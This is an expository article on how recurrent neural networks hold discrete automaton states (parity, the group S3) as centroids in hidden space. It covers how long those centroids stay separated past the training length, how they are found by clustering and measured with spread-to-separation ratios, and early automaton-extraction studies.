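# How neural networks hold discrete states as centroids in hidden space, and how long those centroids stay apart

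## How a continuous hidden state can stand for a symbol

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. This vector holds everything the network retains of the earlier sequence. Some tasks require it to hold something discrete, such as whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. Because the numbers in the vector vary continuously, the network has to represent each possibility by a region of a continuous space. The hidden vectors that stand for one possibility often gather around their mean, called the centroid. As long as these groups stay narrow compared with the distance between them, a simple decoder can tell from the vector which possibility holds. Most of what researchers know about this geometry comes from small recurrent networks, on tasks where the correct state can be computed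 at every step. Much of the work concerns how long the groups stay apart on sequences longer than those used in training.

### Two tasks with known states

The usual model of a discrete process is the finite automaton. It has a set of states, including an initial state, a transition out of each state for every input symbol, and an output for each state (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025, *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*). Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues*, write the transition part as an alphabet Σ of input symbols, a finite set Q of states, a starting state q₀, and a function δ that takes a state and a symbol to the next state. State tracking is the task of identifying the automaton's current state, called the symbolic state, from the input symbols alone.

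Parity is about the smallest such task. The automaton has two states, even and odd. A 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it, so the input 1, 1, 0 takes the automaton from even to odd and back to even, where it stays. A network could also solve parity by summing the ones and taking the remainder after dividing by 2. But Grazzi and colleagues point out that the sum after t steps can be as large as t, so the memory it needs keeps growing, and that the decoder has to imitate a function that keeps alternating between 0 and 1 as the sum increases. A network avoids both problems if it represents even and odd as two fixed places in hidden space.

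The second task has six states, the possible orderings of three objects. Mathematicians call this set of rearrangements the group S3, and write (12) for the swap of the first and second positions and (23) for the swap of the second and third. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, give the example of (12), (23), (12), starting from the identity, the arrangement in which nothing has moved:

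| Input | Order of the objects | Symbolic state |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | A B C | identity |
| (12) | B A C | (12) |
| (23) | B C A | (123), all three shifted in a circle |
| (12) | C B A | (13) |

The three swaps together exchange the first object with the third. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) presents the same sequence as a short program. The variables x, y and z start at 0, 1 and 2, and three lines of code swap x with y, y with z, and x with y again, which leaves x holding 2. S3 is harder than parity partly because order matters. The inputs (12), (23) lead to B C A, while (23), (12) lead to C A B, so counting how often each swap occurred is not enough to recover the state.

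### The hidden state and its readout

In general form, a recurrent network computes

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, x_t),

where x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the hidden state after that step, and f is the update rule, the same at every step. To produce an answer, the simplest networks apply a linear readout: they multiply h_t by a matrix, which yields one score for each symbolic state, and the highest score wins.

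The centroid of a symbolic state such as "odd" is the average of the hidden states the network reaches, over many sequences, when the correct state is "odd". Nearest-centroid decoding assigns a new hidden state h to the closest centroid. This rule is closely related to the linear readout. Since ‖h‖² contributes equally to the squared distance from h to every centroid c, the closest centroid is the one with the largest c·h − ½‖c‖², which is a linear score plus a constant. A trained readout need not use exactly these weights, but the nearest-centroid rule has a simple margin. A hidden state still decodes correctly if its distance from its own centroid is less than half the distance from that centroid to the nearest other one.

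A hidden state of three numbers is enough to represent the six states of S3. Suppose it starts at (1, 2, 3) and each swap exchanges two entries. The six reachable vectors are the corners of a regular hexagon, with neighbouring corners √2 apart. Each corner is the reference representation of one symbolic state, the fixed point that stands for that state in an exact solution. The decoder still identifies the right state if the error is shorter than about 0.71. Training does not usually find such an exact solution, and in a trained network an observer can instead measure the centroid of the cloud of hidden vectors for each state. A trained network can still behave much like an automaton. With noise added to the recurrent units during training, the networks in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) developed clusters of activations and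 moved between them as an automaton moves between states.

### Why small errors matter

An automaton is always exactly in a state such as "even", but a network's continuous hidden state can be slightly off from the value that represents it. These errors arise because trained weights only approximate an exact solution and computer arithmetic rounds. Each step starts from the result of the last one, so an error that would be negligible in a single calculation passes through the same update repeatedly. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) notes that applying the same recurrent weights repeatedly can amplify noise, a difficulty that networks without recurrence do not face.

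Rounding alone can noticeably reduce a large model's accuracy. Liou, Nover and colleagues (2026) explain in *ReplaySSM* that when a language model stores its recurrent state in a low-precision format, the rounded value both produces the current output and feeds the next update, so the rounding error re-enters the recurrence at every step. Weng, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Lost in Rounding*, measured the effect on six open models that combine attention with recurrent layers, changing only the number format of the stored state. On 590 competition-mathematics problems, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 85.6% with a 32-bit state to 70.8% with a 16-bit one, mostly because many more runs hit the output limit before finishing. The 16-bit format keeps eight significant bits, so when an update changes a stored value by less than about one part in 512, rounding to the nearest value discards the change.

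Rounding up or down at random, so that the errors average out, brought accuracy back to 87.6% in the same 16-bit format. This suggests that the lost accuracy came more from errors accumulating in one direction than from the low precision itself. The experiment did not involve centroids or known symbolic states, so it is evidence about the general risk of rounding errors, not about the geometry of centroids. One of the six models also showed no effect.

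### Affine and state-dependent updates

Whether an error survives depends on the update rule. An affine recurrence has the form

h_t = A(x_t) h_{t−1} + b(x_t),

where the matrix A and the vector b may depend on the input but not on the hidden state. Any other update is state-dependent: its effect on a small error varies with where in hidden space the error occurs. Two parity trackers, each with a hidden state of a single number, show what this changes.

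The first tracker comes from Chung and colleagues. It starts at h = 1, multiplies h by +1 when the input is 0, and multiplies it by −1 when the input is 1. The sign of h shows whether the number of 1s so far is even (positive) or odd (negative). With exact arithmetic, the tracker stays correct indefinitely. If an error moves h from 1 to 0.9, later inputs change only its sign, so h is still 0.1 away from its correct value after a million steps. This single error is harmless because the decoder tolerates any error below 1. But repeated errors can add up. If every step also subtracts 0.001, a long run of 0s takes h from 1 to 0, the border between even and odd, in 1,000 steps.

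The second tracker replaces the multiplication by

h ← tanh(3ah), with a = +1 for input 0 and a = −1 for input 1.

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that squeezes every number into the range between −1 and 1. The two resting places are now about +0.995 and −0.995, the nonzero solutions of h = tanh(3h). If h is pushed from 0.995 down to 0.895, the next step returns it to 0.991, which cuts the error from 0.1 to about 0.004, and the step after that cuts it to about 0.0001. The steady subtraction of 0.001 that makes the first tracker fail leaves this one only about 0.001 off its resting place, no matter how long it runs.

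The two trackers differ in the slope of the update, which is the factor by which it multiplies a small error. In the first tracker, the slope is +1 or −1 everywhere. In the second, its size is 3 at h = 0 and about 0.03 near the resting places, so the update pushes values away from the border and squeezes them together near the two references. If an affine tracker used a smaller multiplier, such as 0.9 instead of 1, errors would shrink, but the distance between the two states would shrink by the same factor. The ratio of spread to separation, which Chung and colleagues call q(t), would therefore stay the same. They prove a general version of this limit for affine updates that preserve their states exactly. It also applies to the three-number S3 tracker, where exchanging two entries rearranges an error without making it smaller.

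State dependence alone does not guarantee that a tracker keeps the right state. With tanh(0.5ah) in place of tanh(3ah), both states collapse to 0. And if an error is big enough to carry h across the border between the states, the second tracker then moves h towards the wrong one.

Models with affine updates include state-space models such as Mamba, which mostly multiply each number in the hidden state by its own factor; linear attention, which adds each new item to a matrix-valued memory; and delta-rule models such as DeltaNet, which remove part of what the memory holds under a given key before writing the new value. Many of these models compute their multipliers from the input in complicated ways, but the multipliers don't depend on the hidden state, so for a given input the update is still affine in that state. Models with state-dependent updates include the classical tanh network and gated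 networks such as the LSTM, whose gates (multipliers that control how much to keep) depend on the hidden state.

Some affine models cannot run even the first parity tracker. Grazzi and colleagues proved that linear recurrent networks with finite precision cannot solve parity at arbitrary lengths if their update matrices have only non-negative real eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix scales vectors that it keeps on the same line). Standard Mamba and DeltaNet have only such eigenvalues. When every input is a one, their states settle down or grow without alternating. Allowing negative eigenvalues removes this particular obstacle.

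Designers accept these limits for speed. Shakerinava and colleagues explain that two affine updates in a row make a single affine update, so a computer can combine the steps of a sequence in parallel, in a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the length. In *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show that nonlinear recurrent networks can express problems that, on standard assumptions in complexity theory, linear ones cannot, and that this added power makes them harder to parallelize. They estimate that it likely multiplies sequential running time by 16 to 20 for inputs of 64,000 to a million tokens. Affine layers are now widely used. Liou and colleagues list Nemotron-3, Qwen3.5 through Qwen3.8, Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash among the production models that interleave them with attention.

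### Running past the training length

Training uses sequences up to some maximum length, called the training length. A recurrent network can continue past it, because each update needs only the last hidden state and the next input. A rollout is one run of the network over an input sequence, often a very long one. Length generalization means that the network performs as well past the training length as within it. For language models, *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) defines this precisely using perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. After perplexity reaches its lowest value within the training length, it must never rise above that value.

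State-tracking tasks are scored by accuracy instead of perplexity. Shakerinava and colleagues trained on sequences of up to 60 symbols, tested on up to 1,000, and reported the longest length at which accuracy stayed above 90%. Chung and colleagues used nearly the same protocol and call the result the max-passing length. Van Rossem and Saxe tested across a much wider gap in length. They trained a network of 100 recurrent units on every parity sequence of up to 10 symbols, and its error went to zero both on those sequences and on sequences of up to 10,000.

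Buitrago Ruiz and Gu trace failures to hidden states that did not occur in training. In one small Mamba-2 model trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, the spread of the values in the state nearly doubled between position 2,048 and position 8,192, so a readout fitted to the earlier values may not work on the later ones. An automaton doesn't have this problem. One that tracks parity, for example, uses the same two states at step 10,000 as at step 10. A network shares this advantage while its hidden states stay close to fixed centroids, but loses it as they drift.

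## Finding the centroids and measuring their separation

To test whether a trained network keeps its hidden states near fixed centroids, a researcher locates the centroids and then compares the width of each group of hidden states with the distance between groups. The method for locating the centroids depends on whether the correct symbolic state is known at every step.

### Centroids from known states

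When the task comes with an automaton, the researcher can run it beside the network. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) give a short algorithm for this in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*. For each input word, the algorithm sets the automaton to its initial state and the network to its initial hidden state, and stores the two states as a pair. It then feeds each symbol of the word to both, storing the new pair after each one. This labels each hidden vector with the symbolic state that was correct at that point. The labels come from the automaton, not the network's output, so a vector from a step where the network answers wrongly still gets the label of the state it should have represented. In their experiments, 2,000 words gave about 10,000 different vectors. For LSTMs, which carry two vectors from step to step, they joined the two into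 one.

Averaging the vectors that share a label gives the centroids. A researcher can average over all steps together, which yields one pooled centroid per symbolic state, or compute the average afresh at each step. The time-current centroid of state g is

c_g(t) = the mean of h_{i,t} over all rollouts i whose correct state at step t is g.

Chung and colleagues use time-current centroids. On S3, they run each trained network on 200 new sequences of 1,500 steps, 25 times the training length, and compute six centroids at every step.

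The two kinds of centroid differ when the groups move. Suppose the hidden values for "even" are all 1 during the first half of a rollout and all 3 during the second half. The pooled centroid is 2, and every value is a distance of 1 from it. The time-current centroid is first 1 and then 3, and every value is a distance of 0 from it. Pooling therefore makes a tight moving group look wide. Distances from the time-current centroids don't show the movement at all, which causes a different problem described below.

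Labels also allow a preliminary test that takes little computation. Muškardin and colleagues fitted two standard linear classifiers, linear discriminant analysis and logistic regression, to the labelled vectors. If flat boundaries can't separate the states, the k-means algorithm generally won't find accurate clusters, because its boundaries also consist of flat pieces. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because states can be linearly separable without forming narrow groups around centroids, as when two broad clouds touch along a plane.

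### Clusters without labels

A clustering algorithm groups the hidden vectors without using state labels. Researchers use one when they have no automaton to supply labels, or when they want to know whether the groups are distinct enough to find without labels.

In k-means, the researcher chooses the number of clusters, k. The algorithm places k centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The method works best for compact groups of similar width. The boundary between two clusters always lies halfway between their centres, so k-means may split a long, thin group in two.

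DBSCAN clusters vectors without using centres. It finds regions where at least a chosen number of vectors lie within a radius ε of one another, and merges regions that are close together. The clusters can have any shape, and their number follows from the data. But a single radius has to suit every group, and a thin bridge of vectors between two groups can merge them.

Mean shift finds peaks in the density of the vectors. It repeatedly moves each candidate centre to the mean of the vectors within a set distance of it, called the bandwidth, until the centre stops at a peak. A smaller bandwidth produces more peaks and therefore more clusters.

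K-means, DBSCAN and mean shift each require the researcher to choose a scale, set by k, ε and the bandwidth respectively. Muškardin and colleagues started from n, the number of states in the smallest automaton for the task, and tried k = n − 1, n, n + 1, 2n, 4n, 6n and 8n. For DBSCAN they tried multiples of the default radius of 0.5, and for mean shift they divided the software's bandwidth estimate by up to 8. They tried values of k well above n because a network may keep one symbolic state in several places. When they set the weights of a tanh network by hand to copy an automaton, it formed a separate cluster for each combination of state and input symbol, which means four clusters for parity instead of two. Their languages had at most six symbols, so 6n clusters would be enough for a network of this kind.

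If n is unknown, the usual advice is to choose a large k and simplify afterwards. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (Marzouk, 2020) describes the general procedure. After clustering, the researcher records which cluster the network moves to from each cluster on each input symbol. If vectors from one cluster go to different clusters on the same symbol, the researcher keeps the most frequent destination. The clusters and transitions form an automaton, which a standard algorithm minimizes by merging states that behave the same on every further input. Minimization can remove duplicate clusters, but it can't split a cluster that mixes two symbolic states, so choosing too large a k does less harm than choosing one that is too small.

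An older approach divides hidden space into a grid of equal cells and treats each occupied cell as a state. Marzouk notes that the result depends heavily on the grid's resolution and that the number of states can grow exponentially with the dimension of the hidden space. With 100 units, splitting each unit's range in half gives 2¹⁰⁰ cells.

### Scoring clusters against the automaton

Once the clusters exist, the automaton's labels can show how well they match the symbolic states. Muškardin and colleagues score the match with entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of labels is. Let n_k be the number of vectors in cluster k, n_{s,k} the number of these whose correct state is s, and |Q| the number of states. The ambiguity of the cluster is

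amb(k) = −Σ_s (n_{s,k} / n_k) · log_{|Q|}(n_{s,k} / n_k),

where states that don't occur in the cluster contribute 0. Taking the logarithm to the base |Q| keeps the score between 0, when all vectors in the cluster share one state, and 1, when every state is equally common. The ambiguity of a whole clustering is the plain average over clusters or, more often, an average that weights each cluster by its number of vectors.

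A parity network might have two clusters, one with 90 "even" and 10 "odd" vectors and an ambiguity of 0.47, and the other with 10 "odd" vectors and an ambiguity of 0. The plain average of the two ambiguities is 0.23, and the average weighted by cluster size is 0.43. The weighted average is closer to the ambiguity a user of the clusters would encounter, since most vectors are in the mixed cluster.

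Normalized mutual information is the more common score, but it also penalizes extra clusters. Muškardin and colleagues avoided it because a perfect clustering with a few extra clusters can score below one that has fewer clusters but mixes states. For example, suppose "even" and "odd" are equally frequent and a network keeps each in two pure clusters of equal size. With the usual normalization, these four clusters score 0.67, while two equal clusters in which 5% of the vectors belong to the wrong state score 0.71.

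Ambiguity has the opposite weakness, because it is 0 when every vector forms its own cluster, even though such a clustering is useless. Mean shift at its smallest bandwidth came close to this, producing up to 1,500 clusters from about 2,500 vectors. Muškardin and colleagues concede that such clusters hardly group anything and that this weakens their finding. An ambiguity score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of clusters. The score also doesn't measure distance. Two pure clusters that almost touch get the same score as two that are far apart, although a much smaller error would merge the first pair.

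### Spread, separation and their ratio

Chung and colleagues measure distances directly. They first apply the readout matrix W_out, so that they compare the vectors in readout space, where the network chooses its answer. The within-class spread is

R(t) = the mean over rollouts i of ‖W_out(h_{i,t} − c_g(t))‖, where g is the correct state of rollout i at step t.

The separation is the distance between the two closest centroids,

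M(t) = min over g ≠ g′ of ‖W_out(c_g(t) − c_{g′}(t))‖,

and the distinguishability ratio is q(t) = R(t) / M(t). Multiplying all readout weights by the same number changes R and M equally, so it leaves q alone.

Chung and colleagues call the states readable while q(t) is below 1/2. This threshold comes from nearest-centroid decoding. By the triangle inequality, a vector at the average distance R from its own centroid is certain to be closer to that centroid than to any other if R is less than half of M. A vector farther than half of M from its centroid may still be decoded correctly, because its error may point away from the neighbouring centroids.

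A small example of the measure uses eight rollouts of a one-number parity tracker, in which positive values again stand for "even". At each of the two steps below, four rollouts should be "even" and four "odd".

| Step | Correct state | Hidden values | Centroid | Distances from centroid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | even | 1.10, 1.05, 0.95, 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 |
| 20 | odd | −1.10, −1.05, −0.95, −0.90 | −1.0 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.10 |
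| 400 | even | 1.7, 0.9, 0.5, −0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 |
| 400 | odd | −1.7, −0.9, −0.5, 0.3 | −0.7 | 1.0, 0.2, 0.2, 1.0 |

At step 20, the eight distances average R = 0.075 and the centroids are M = 2 apart, so q = 0.04. By step 400, R grows to 0.6 and M shrinks to 1.4, so q = 0.43. If the readout gives "even" the score h and "odd" the score −h, all distances in readout space are √2 times as large, so q is the same.

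At step 400 the ratio q is still below 1/2, yet nearest-centroid decoding gets two of the eight rollouts wrong. The value −0.3 belongs to "even" but lies nearer to the centroid of "odd", and 0.3 belongs to "odd" but lies nearer to the centroid of "even". This can happen because R is an average, so many small distances can offset a few large ones. But q still limits the number of errors. Only rollouts at distance M/2 or more from their own centroid can be decoded wrongly, and because distances are never negative, their share can't exceed R divided by M/2, which is 2q. Decoding is therefore at least 90% accurate whenever q is 0.05 or less, a much stricter threshold than 1/2. At q = 0.43 the limit on errors is 86%, which guarantees only 14% accuracy.

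Because M is a minimum, it can bias q in the other direction, making the states look less separated than most of them are. Suppose that two of the six S3 centroids are 0.5 apart, all other pairs are at least 2 apart, and every group has an average spread of 0.3. Then q is 0.6, although for four of the six states the spread is at most 0.15 times the distance to the nearest neighbouring centroid. A threshold on q is best treated as a rough marker of trouble. In the networks that Chung and colleagues trained, accuracy typically broke down closer to q = 1 than to q = 1/2.

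### Spread in the directions that separate the states

Some of the spread does not affect which centroid is nearest. Suppose a network has two hidden numbers, the centroids of "even" and "odd" are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the second number varies between −3 and 3. The second number adds the same amount to the squared distance from each centroid, so it never changes which is closer. Only movement along the line through the two centroids can do that. With more states, the differences between centroids span several dimensions and form the symbolic subspace, which has at most five dimensions for six centroids.

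To find this subspace at step t, Chung and colleagues work in latent space, before the readout. They subtract the mean of the six centroids from each centroid, stack the results into a matrix, and take its five leading singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions that cover all the differences between the centroids. They then split each latent vector's deviation from its centroid into a part inside the subspace and a part at right angles to it. By Pythagoras, the squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole. To keep that property when they combine rollouts, they use the root-mean-square spread instead of the mean distance. They divide each part's spread by the smallest distance between centroids to get two ratios, one for the spread inside the subspace, which can confuse states, and one for the spread outside it.

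Root-mean-square values are larger than plain averages when distances vary, so these ratios are not on the same scale as q(t). At step 400 of the parity example, there is only one direction, so it contains all the spread. The root-mean-square distance is 0.72 and the ratio is 0.52, which is above the threshold even though q, at 0.43, is still below it.

### The crossing time

The crossing time summarizes the curve of q(t) as a single number. In its simplest form, it is the first step at which q(t) ≥ 1/2. A brief spike in q(t) can cause that crossing, especially on S3, where M(t) is the smallest of 15 noisy distance estimates and a chance dip in any one of them can raise q(t).

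For their comparison with accuracy, Chung and colleagues therefore smooth the curve by averaging R and M separately over 50 steps and dividing the averages. The crossing time is the first step after the training length from which the smoothed ratio stays at or above 1/2 for 50 steps. It doesn't change if the ratio later falls back below 1/2. The measure doesn't distinguish among runs that are already above the threshold when the training length ends, since they all cross at the next step. Runs that never cross have no crossing time.

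### Cases in which the ratio misleads

Drift that all rollouts share doesn't show in q(t). Suppose an error that builds up equally in every rollout adds 1.2 to each of the eight values at step 20. The centroids move from 1 and −1 to 2.2 and 0.2, but the spread is still 0.075, the separation is still 2, and q is still 0.04. The readout was fixed at the end of training, so its border is still at 0. All eight values are now positive, so the network outputs "even" every time and is wrong in half of the rollouts. Measuring later vectors against centroids from within the training length would reveal the shift. Chung and colleagues use both kinds of reference. Their proof follows the error relative to a fixed reference representation, whereas the R(t) they plot is relative to a centroid that moves with the group.

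The opposite mistake, a high ratio without any errors, occurs when a network stores one symbolic state in several tight clusters. Suppose a parity network's readout gives these pairs of scores, the first for "even" and the second for "odd":

| Correct state | Scores in one cluster | Scores in the other | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | (5, 3) | (11, 9) | (8, 6) |
| odd | (3, 5) | (9, 11) | (6, 8) |

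The higher score is correct in all four clusters, always by a margin of 2. Yet every vector is 4.2 from its centroid, the centroids are only 2.8 apart, and q is 1.5. This is partly because adding the same amount to all scores counts as distance in readout space but never changes which score is highest. Clustering handles this case correctly, since the four clusters have zero ambiguity. Using a separate centroid for each combination of state and last input symbol would also work, if that is what distinguishes the clusters. The hand-built networks of Muškardin and colleagues show that such arrangements are possible.

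The ratio can also differ between latent and readout space. Spread in directions that the readout ignores raises the latent ratio without causing errors, and on S3 Chung and colleagues found the latent ratio to be larger. The readout ratio can also be the larger one. Suppose the centroids are again (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the second number varies by +0.15 or −0.15, equally often. In latent space q is 0.075, so the groups look well separated. But if the readout computes the first number plus ten times the second as the score for "even", and the negative of this for "odd", the small variation becomes ±1.5. The readout ratio is then 0.75, and half of the answers are wrong. Training would remove this flaw on the sequences it covers, but past the training length, spread may appear in directions where the readout's weights had never mattered.

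The last difficulty is that each centroid is estimated from few vectors. With 200 rollouts and six states, a time-current centroid on S3 is the mean of about 33 vectors of 698 numbers each. This mean typically differs from the true mean by 1/√33, or 17%, of the root-mean-square spread, and the errors in two centroids combine to √(2/33), or about 25% of the spread. When the spread fills many dimensions evenly, the two errors almost never point the same way. The estimated centroids therefore stay about a quarter of the spread apart even if the two states have become identical, and the latent ratio levels off near 4 instead of growing without limit. When the spread equals the true separation, the same errors tilt the estimated line between two centroids by about 14 degrees, so the symbolic subspace is also approximate. These high-dimensional effects are weaker in the readout space of S3, which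 has only six dimensions, though its centroids are also means of about 33 vectors.

### Comparison with other statistics

Researchers who study image classifiers have developed similar measures, mostly to follow how groups tighten during training. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained image classifiers long past the point where they made no more errors on the training images. The activations in the last layer before the readout gathered ever more closely around the mean of their class, a pattern they named neural collapse. To measure it, they compute

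Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C.

Here Σ_W is the covariance of the activations around their class means, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall mean, C is the number of classes, and Tr sums the diagonal of the matrix. The dagger marks a pseudoinverse, which inverts Σ_B only in the directions where the class means differ. The statistic therefore ignores harmless spread in other directions, much as the projection onto the symbolic subspace does. But it averages over all classes, so it can stay low while one pair of states collides, which M(t) would show.

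Papyan and colleagues also compared each network's classifications of test images with those of the nearest-class-mean rule, and the disagreement approached zero as training continued. This gives some support for using a nearest-centroid threshold to judge a trained readout. But the test images resembled the training images, while a recurrent network at step 1,000 may be in conditions its training never covered.

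Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, use a simpler quantity for each pair of classes, the class-distance normalized variance:

V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²),

where Var is the mean squared distance of a class's vectors from their mean μ. For two equally wide classes, √V is the root-mean-square spread divided by the separation, so a ratio of 1/2 corresponds to V = 1/4. An advantage of V is that it comes with a proven limit on errors. Galanti and colleagues show that, for k classes with n samples behind each estimated mean, the expected error of nearest-mean classification is at most 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n). With six states and 33 vectors each, this is about 82V, which says nothing unless the ratio is below roughly 0.11. If the groups are spherically symmetric in p dimensions, 1/p replaces the 1 in the last bracket. With p = 698 the limit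 falls to about 2.5V, and nearly all that remains comes from estimating the means.

So the same ratio of spread to separation can go with very different error rates, depending on how many directions share the spread. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, developed a formula that takes this into account. They were studying how a brain or network can learn a new concept from a few examples. The simplest method is nearest-centroid decoding, with the average of each class's few examples, called its prototype, as the centroid. Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky (2024), in *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, give the main terms of the signal-to-noise ratio for class a against class b:

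SNR = ½ · [‖Δ‖² + (S_b²/S_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(D_a m) + ‖Δ·U_b‖²/m + ‖Δ·U_a‖²].

S_a and S_b are the overall radii of the two groups, Δ is the difference between their centroids in units of S_a, and m is the number of examples per prototype. D_a is the effective number of dimensions over which group a spreads; a group that varies equally in 25 directions has D_a = 25. The terms with U measure how much each group varies along the line between the centroids. The second term in the numerator is a bias against the wider group, and this bias shrinks as m grows. The predicted error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds the SNR.

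With many examples per prototype, the terms divided by m vanish, and the SNR becomes half the distance between the centroids divided by the spread along the line that joins them. The threshold for q contains the same factor of one half, but here only the spread in one direction counts. Suppose the root-mean-square spread equals the separation. If all of it lies along the line between the centroids, the SNR is 0.5 and the predicted error is 31%. If it is divided evenly among 25 dimensions, the SNR is 2.5 and the predicted error is 0.6%. Estimating each centroid from 33 vectors raises the error in the second case only to about 0.8%, while using a single example per class raises it to 7%. A few dozen vectors are thus enough to classify well here, even though they distort the measured distances between centroids. Dimensions that carry only noise still increase the error when there are few examples.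 *When predict can also explain* (2024) applies the formula to vectors that contain the relevant variables plus such extra dimensions, and the predicted error rises steadily with the strength of the noise.

For the eight parity rollouts, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | Step 20 | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|
| q(t) | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| Root-mean-square spread / separation | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Class-distance normalized variance | 0.002 | 0.27 |
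| Neural-collapse statistic | 0.003 | 0.53 |
| SNR with known centroids | 12.6 | 0.97 |
| Error predicted from the SNR | about 0 | 17% |
| Actual share of errors | 0 | 25% |

All of the measures show the deterioration, but only the SNR can be converted into an error rate. That conversion assumes that the values follow a normal distribution, and eight rollouts are too few to confirm or rule that out.

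## Clustering studies of trained recurrent networks

Researchers began looking for automaton states inside recurrent networks in the late 1980s, using networks with only a few hidden units. Later studies covered larger networks and many more of them. In most of these later studies, the hidden states of trained networks form clusters that match the automaton's states, but usually with several clusters per state.

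### Early studies and automaton extraction

In *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) trained a network with three hidden units to predict the next letter in strings from a small grammar. The grammar is an automaton whose arrows carry letters, and each string is a path through its nodes. Each of the five letters appears on two arrows, so the current letter alone doesn't determine what may follow. After training on 60,000 strings averaging seven letters, the network correctly sorted 70,000 random strings into those that followed the grammar (0.3%) and those that didn't. It also predicted exactly the legal continuations at every step of strings more than 100 letters long, although the longest training strings had only 30.

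They then recorded the hidden vectors for a small set of strings and ran a hierarchical cluster analysis, which joins similar vectors into groups and similar groups into larger ones. The vectors formed one large group per node, regardless of the letter just read. Within each large group, smaller groups reflected the route to the node. For example, strings ending in VV, PS and XS led to the same node, and their vectors fell in separate parts of the same large group. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, likewise found that the hidden vectors carried information about the entire path.

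A network can use these small differences. In another experiment, Cleeremans and colleagues limited strings to eight letters and trained a network with 15 hidden units on 21 of the 43 legal strings. It learned to predict different continuations after TSSXXV and TSSSXXV, which lead to the same node but leave room for different numbers of further letters. Under the length limit, the two strings correspond to different symbolic states. Points that seem spread around one centroid may therefore represent several states of a larger automaton.

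The match between groups and nodes also depended on the size of the network. Networks with more hidden units than the task required passed the same tests, but their groups no longer matched the nodes clearly. These networks tended to form separate groups for different arrows, so one node had several groups.

Trained networks lost some information quickly. Cleeremans and colleagues built a grammar in which the last letter depended on the first, but the letters between them did not. After 2.4 million letters of training, a network with 15 hidden units still predicted both endings equally. When the probabilities of the middle letters depended slightly on the first letter, the network predicted the right ending in 67% of strings, but its accuracy fell to chance with seven letters in between. Training on next-letter prediction did little to preserve a distinction that didn't affect the next few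 predictions.

Other researchers turned the groups into automata. Giles and colleagues (1992) used the grid method described earlier. Watrous and Kuhn, in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks*, extracted automata from second-order networks, in which the input multiplies the hidden state instead of being added to it, and reported solutions that recognized strings of any length. In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, networks trained only on short strings often classified every test string correctly, up to a length of 1,000. But Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, in *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, found that second-order networks could form discrete clusters during training and still be unstable on long test strings, so they changed the network's design.

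### Kolen's objection

In *Fool's Gold* (1994), Kolen argued that extraction can produce an automaton that the network does not contain. In automata theory, two situations count as the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every sequence of future inputs. Extraction methods assign two hidden vectors to one state because they are close together, which doesn't guarantee that they will lead to the same outputs later.

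Kolen's example is a network of three tanh units that runs without input and outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. A thousand starting vectors, all within 0.01 of one point, give the same output at first. By the seventh step some give A and others B, and after 50 steps the vectors have spread over the whole region that the network visits. Smaller cells only delay the split. If distances double at every step, halving the width of a cell delays it by one step. The network is deterministic, but an observer who sees only which cell it is in would describe a machine that chooses its next state at random.

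Kolen also showed that the choice of cells can determine how complex a system appears. In one example, points move around a circle at various constant speeds, and an observer regularly records whether each one is in the right half (r) or the left half (l). The record consists of runs of r, each followed by a run of l of nearly the same length. A finite automaton can't generate exactly these sequences for every speed, because it would have to count runs of unlimited length. A context-free grammar, which is the next more powerful kind of description, can. If the observer divides the circle into three cells instead of two, even a context-free grammar is not enough, although the motion is the same.

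These examples show that extraction can mislead, but not how often it does so in trained networks. Kolen chose the three-unit network's weights to make it chaotic, and the network had no task. A network that tracks parity correctly for thousands of steps can't be scattering vectors of the same state across its output border. Stretching in part of hidden space is also harmless if the hidden states don't go there. The tanh parity tracker described earlier triples small errors near h = 0 but shrinks them near its two resting places, where its hidden state normally stays.

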